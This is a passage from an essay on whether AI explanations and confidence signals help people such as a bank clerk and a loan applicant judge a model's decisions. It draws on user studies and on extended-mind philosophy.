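Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but this understates the value of the full reasoning. People who read it accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they read arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. Even the best groups were right only 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

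People may also read an explanation less critically if they like its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed and trusted more also found fewer errors. Missing the errors could instead have led them to agree, since they had less reason to object. Either way, a clerk who already thinks an applicant is a bad risk is not the best person to check the model's reasons for refusing him. The problem is older than language models. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, which found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right.

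A model's probabilities may contain useful information about its reliability that its explanations don't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible responses. The study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, with 301 participants. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's confidence would be higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. People who had read the model's ordinary explanations would be more confident in the right one only about 59 or 60% of the time.

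Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did better when the wording matched the model's confidence, with low-confidence answers beginning "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated this improvement by selecting the trials in which the wording happened to match. Participants also had to answer some of the questions themselves, and matched wording didn't make those answers more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to give a better one.

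A clerk could benefit from such a warning without learning anything about how the model reached its decision. But the warning would be far from perfect. Moore's *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions, using the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues. Most results fall between 70 and 85 out of 100. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong a quarter of the time would have to withhold more than half of its valid answers to reduce its errors to 5 per cent.

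### What the applicant can check

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) separates three abilities that a single question about understanding would mix together: seeing what each step in the reasoning does, finding the step that went wrong, and trusting the answer only as far as the visible evidence supports it. The paper also cites earlier findings that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, and that people verify it only when doing so takes little effort.

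The applicant has an advantage over people judging an exam answer they can't work out, because he can check his bank statement within minutes to see whether he missed the March payment. But he can't tell from the statement whether that affected the decision. If the letter is right about his record but wrong about the reason for the decision, checking his record could even make him trust the letter more.

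These experiments show that readers are poor at judging a model from its explanations, but none of them asked people to challenge a decision about themselves. An applicant who has to argue only about his own bank statement may do considerably better than the participants did. To contest the reason for the decision, he still needs help from someone with access to the model.

### Fluent use

The clerk usually doesn't complain, because he wants to get through his files and an explanation on every screen would slow him down. Andrada and colleagues describe the same conflict in a navigation app. Repeated interruptions to explain route changes would be dangerous for a driver in heavy traffic, who needs to think about the road. When she plans the journey at home, she may want to know why the app prefers one road, or change how it chooses. The same app can show her how it works before the trip and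 let her use it without thinking about it while she drives.

Andrada and colleagues connect these two needs with two kinds of agency. Fluent use helps people to act, while insight helps them to reflect on what they are doing and reorganise it. A technology can support one without the other. Facebook users can easily keep up with their friends but can see or change very little about how the algorithm chooses posts. Some industrial decision systems are probably easy to inspect but awkward to use. Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can offer a high degree of both at the same moment.

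They quote Wheeler's observation that a device can have either kind of transparency without the other, but Wheeler is more worried about fluent use. Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* gives the example of a supermarket trolley with a display on its handle that shows how healthy each product is. A real trolley of this kind changed what people bought. Wheeler imagines a later version that uses a neural network to classify the food and shows the result as a colour. Such networks sometimes categorise things differently from people, as the network trained on stop signs did. If the trolley misclassified a product, a practised shopper would follow the colour without noticing the mistake.

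Making the display more intrusive would cost people much of the benefit of using it. Wheeler looks for a "sweet spot" where a device attracts attention without interrupting the task. He compares this to a road sign, which a driver can notice and disagree with while she keeps driving. His evidence comes from another trolley device, which used small lights to show how far food had travelled and a face to show how the shopper's choices compared with other people's. Shoppers said the device didn't disturb them, though it slowed them down, and they compared more products when the face was neutral or unhappy.

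This shows that a simple signal can make people reconsider their shopping, but not that they would reconsider the device. A shopper who responds to an unhappy face by scanning three more products is relying on the same device to judge those too.

At the bank, the signal would have to direct the clerk's attention to the model's possible mistakes. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 files in every 100, and the software flags the low-confidence files, which include 6 of the 10 wrong decisions and 18 of the 90 right ones. The clerk can work quickly through the 76 unflagged files and stop to think about the other 24. Four mistakes still get through, and he will catch the other six only if he can recognise them when he stops. If the software flagged all 100 files, he would soon learn to click past the warnings.

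### When a tool counts as part of the mind

Suppose the clerk becomes so practised with the model that he no longer thinks of it as something he consults. Some philosophers would then ask whether it has become part of his mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that this can happen with much simpler tools. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as someone else would recall it from memory. He always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what he finds. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook serves as his memory.

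Andrada and colleagues, who don't take a side, note that supporters of this view often take transparency-in-use as a sign that a tool has become part of the mind. The view is attractive to anyone who wants to see into machines, because if a model were part of the clerk's mind, its states would be his states, and perhaps he could know them by introspection.

Otto's case suggests that a user could not introspect the machine, even if it counted as part of his mind. Otto finds out what his notebook contains by reading it, and anyone standing beside him could read it too, so this isn't introspection. A supporter of the extended mind can accept this and say that Otto knows some of his own beliefs by perception. Then a person can have a belief without being able to introspect it, and Gopnik and Carruthers would say this is true of everyone's beliefs.

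Evans's method works better for Otto. If someone asks him whether he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, he can answer by opening his notebook, just as the loan officer can answer a similar question by opening the file. Otto can then sincerely say what he believes. But he won't learn from the entry how it got there unless he also wrote that down.

The clerk can do the same with the model. Asked whether he thinks the applicant will default, he runs the file through the model and says yes. If he is willing to stand by that answer, it may express his own belief, whatever role the model played. But when the applicant asks him why, he can only repeat the model's explanation or look for reasons in the file himself. If he looks in the file, he is making up his own mind about the applicant, but he still hasn't found out what led to the model's prediction.

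This would not change if the model were implanted in his skull and sent him its output as a hunch instead of displaying it on a screen. He might introspect the hunch, just as he can notice his own unease about a file, but he would be no more aware of the activations that produced it than he is of his visual cortex. Wheeler describes a wearable device that vibrates whenever its owner faces north, and reports from some users suggest that they stop noticing the device. They presumably learn to feel where north is, but not how the device detects it.

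The implant could also leave the clerk worse off than the screen did. On the screen, he could see that a judgement was the model's and decide whether to agree with it, but he might not know whether a hunch came from the model or from himself. If the applicant asked for a reason, he would probably find a plausible one in the file and sincerely give it. An engineer with access to the implant would then know more about the causes of the clerk's decision than he did.

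A tool that extends the mind in this way joins the processes that a person uses without seeing how they work. Wheeler observes that people are unaware of many of the operations by which their brains classify things and draw inferences, so that in smooth performance "our brains are wholly transparent to us" in the sense that a hammer is to someone using it skilfully. The officer, for example, can remember a name without any idea how she does it. People are completely fluent in using their brains but needed neuroscience to understand them, so fluency with a tool does not by itself give insight into it.

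The officer has some help in using her own mind that the clerk may lack in using the model. She has known her memory all her life and has often found out when it was wrong. She also sometimes feels unsure of a name before she says it, and that feeling, though unreliable, can make her stop and check. The clerk's screen may show equally fluent explanations for a refusal the model made with very high confidence and for one that almost went the other way. He could use a warning that a decision was close without understanding the network, just as she can use a feeling of doubt without understanding her brain.

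What Otto wrote in his notebook also stays there, whereas the developer can replace the clerk's model overnight. The clerk might keep using the new version just as fluently, while judging when to trust it by what he learned from the old one.
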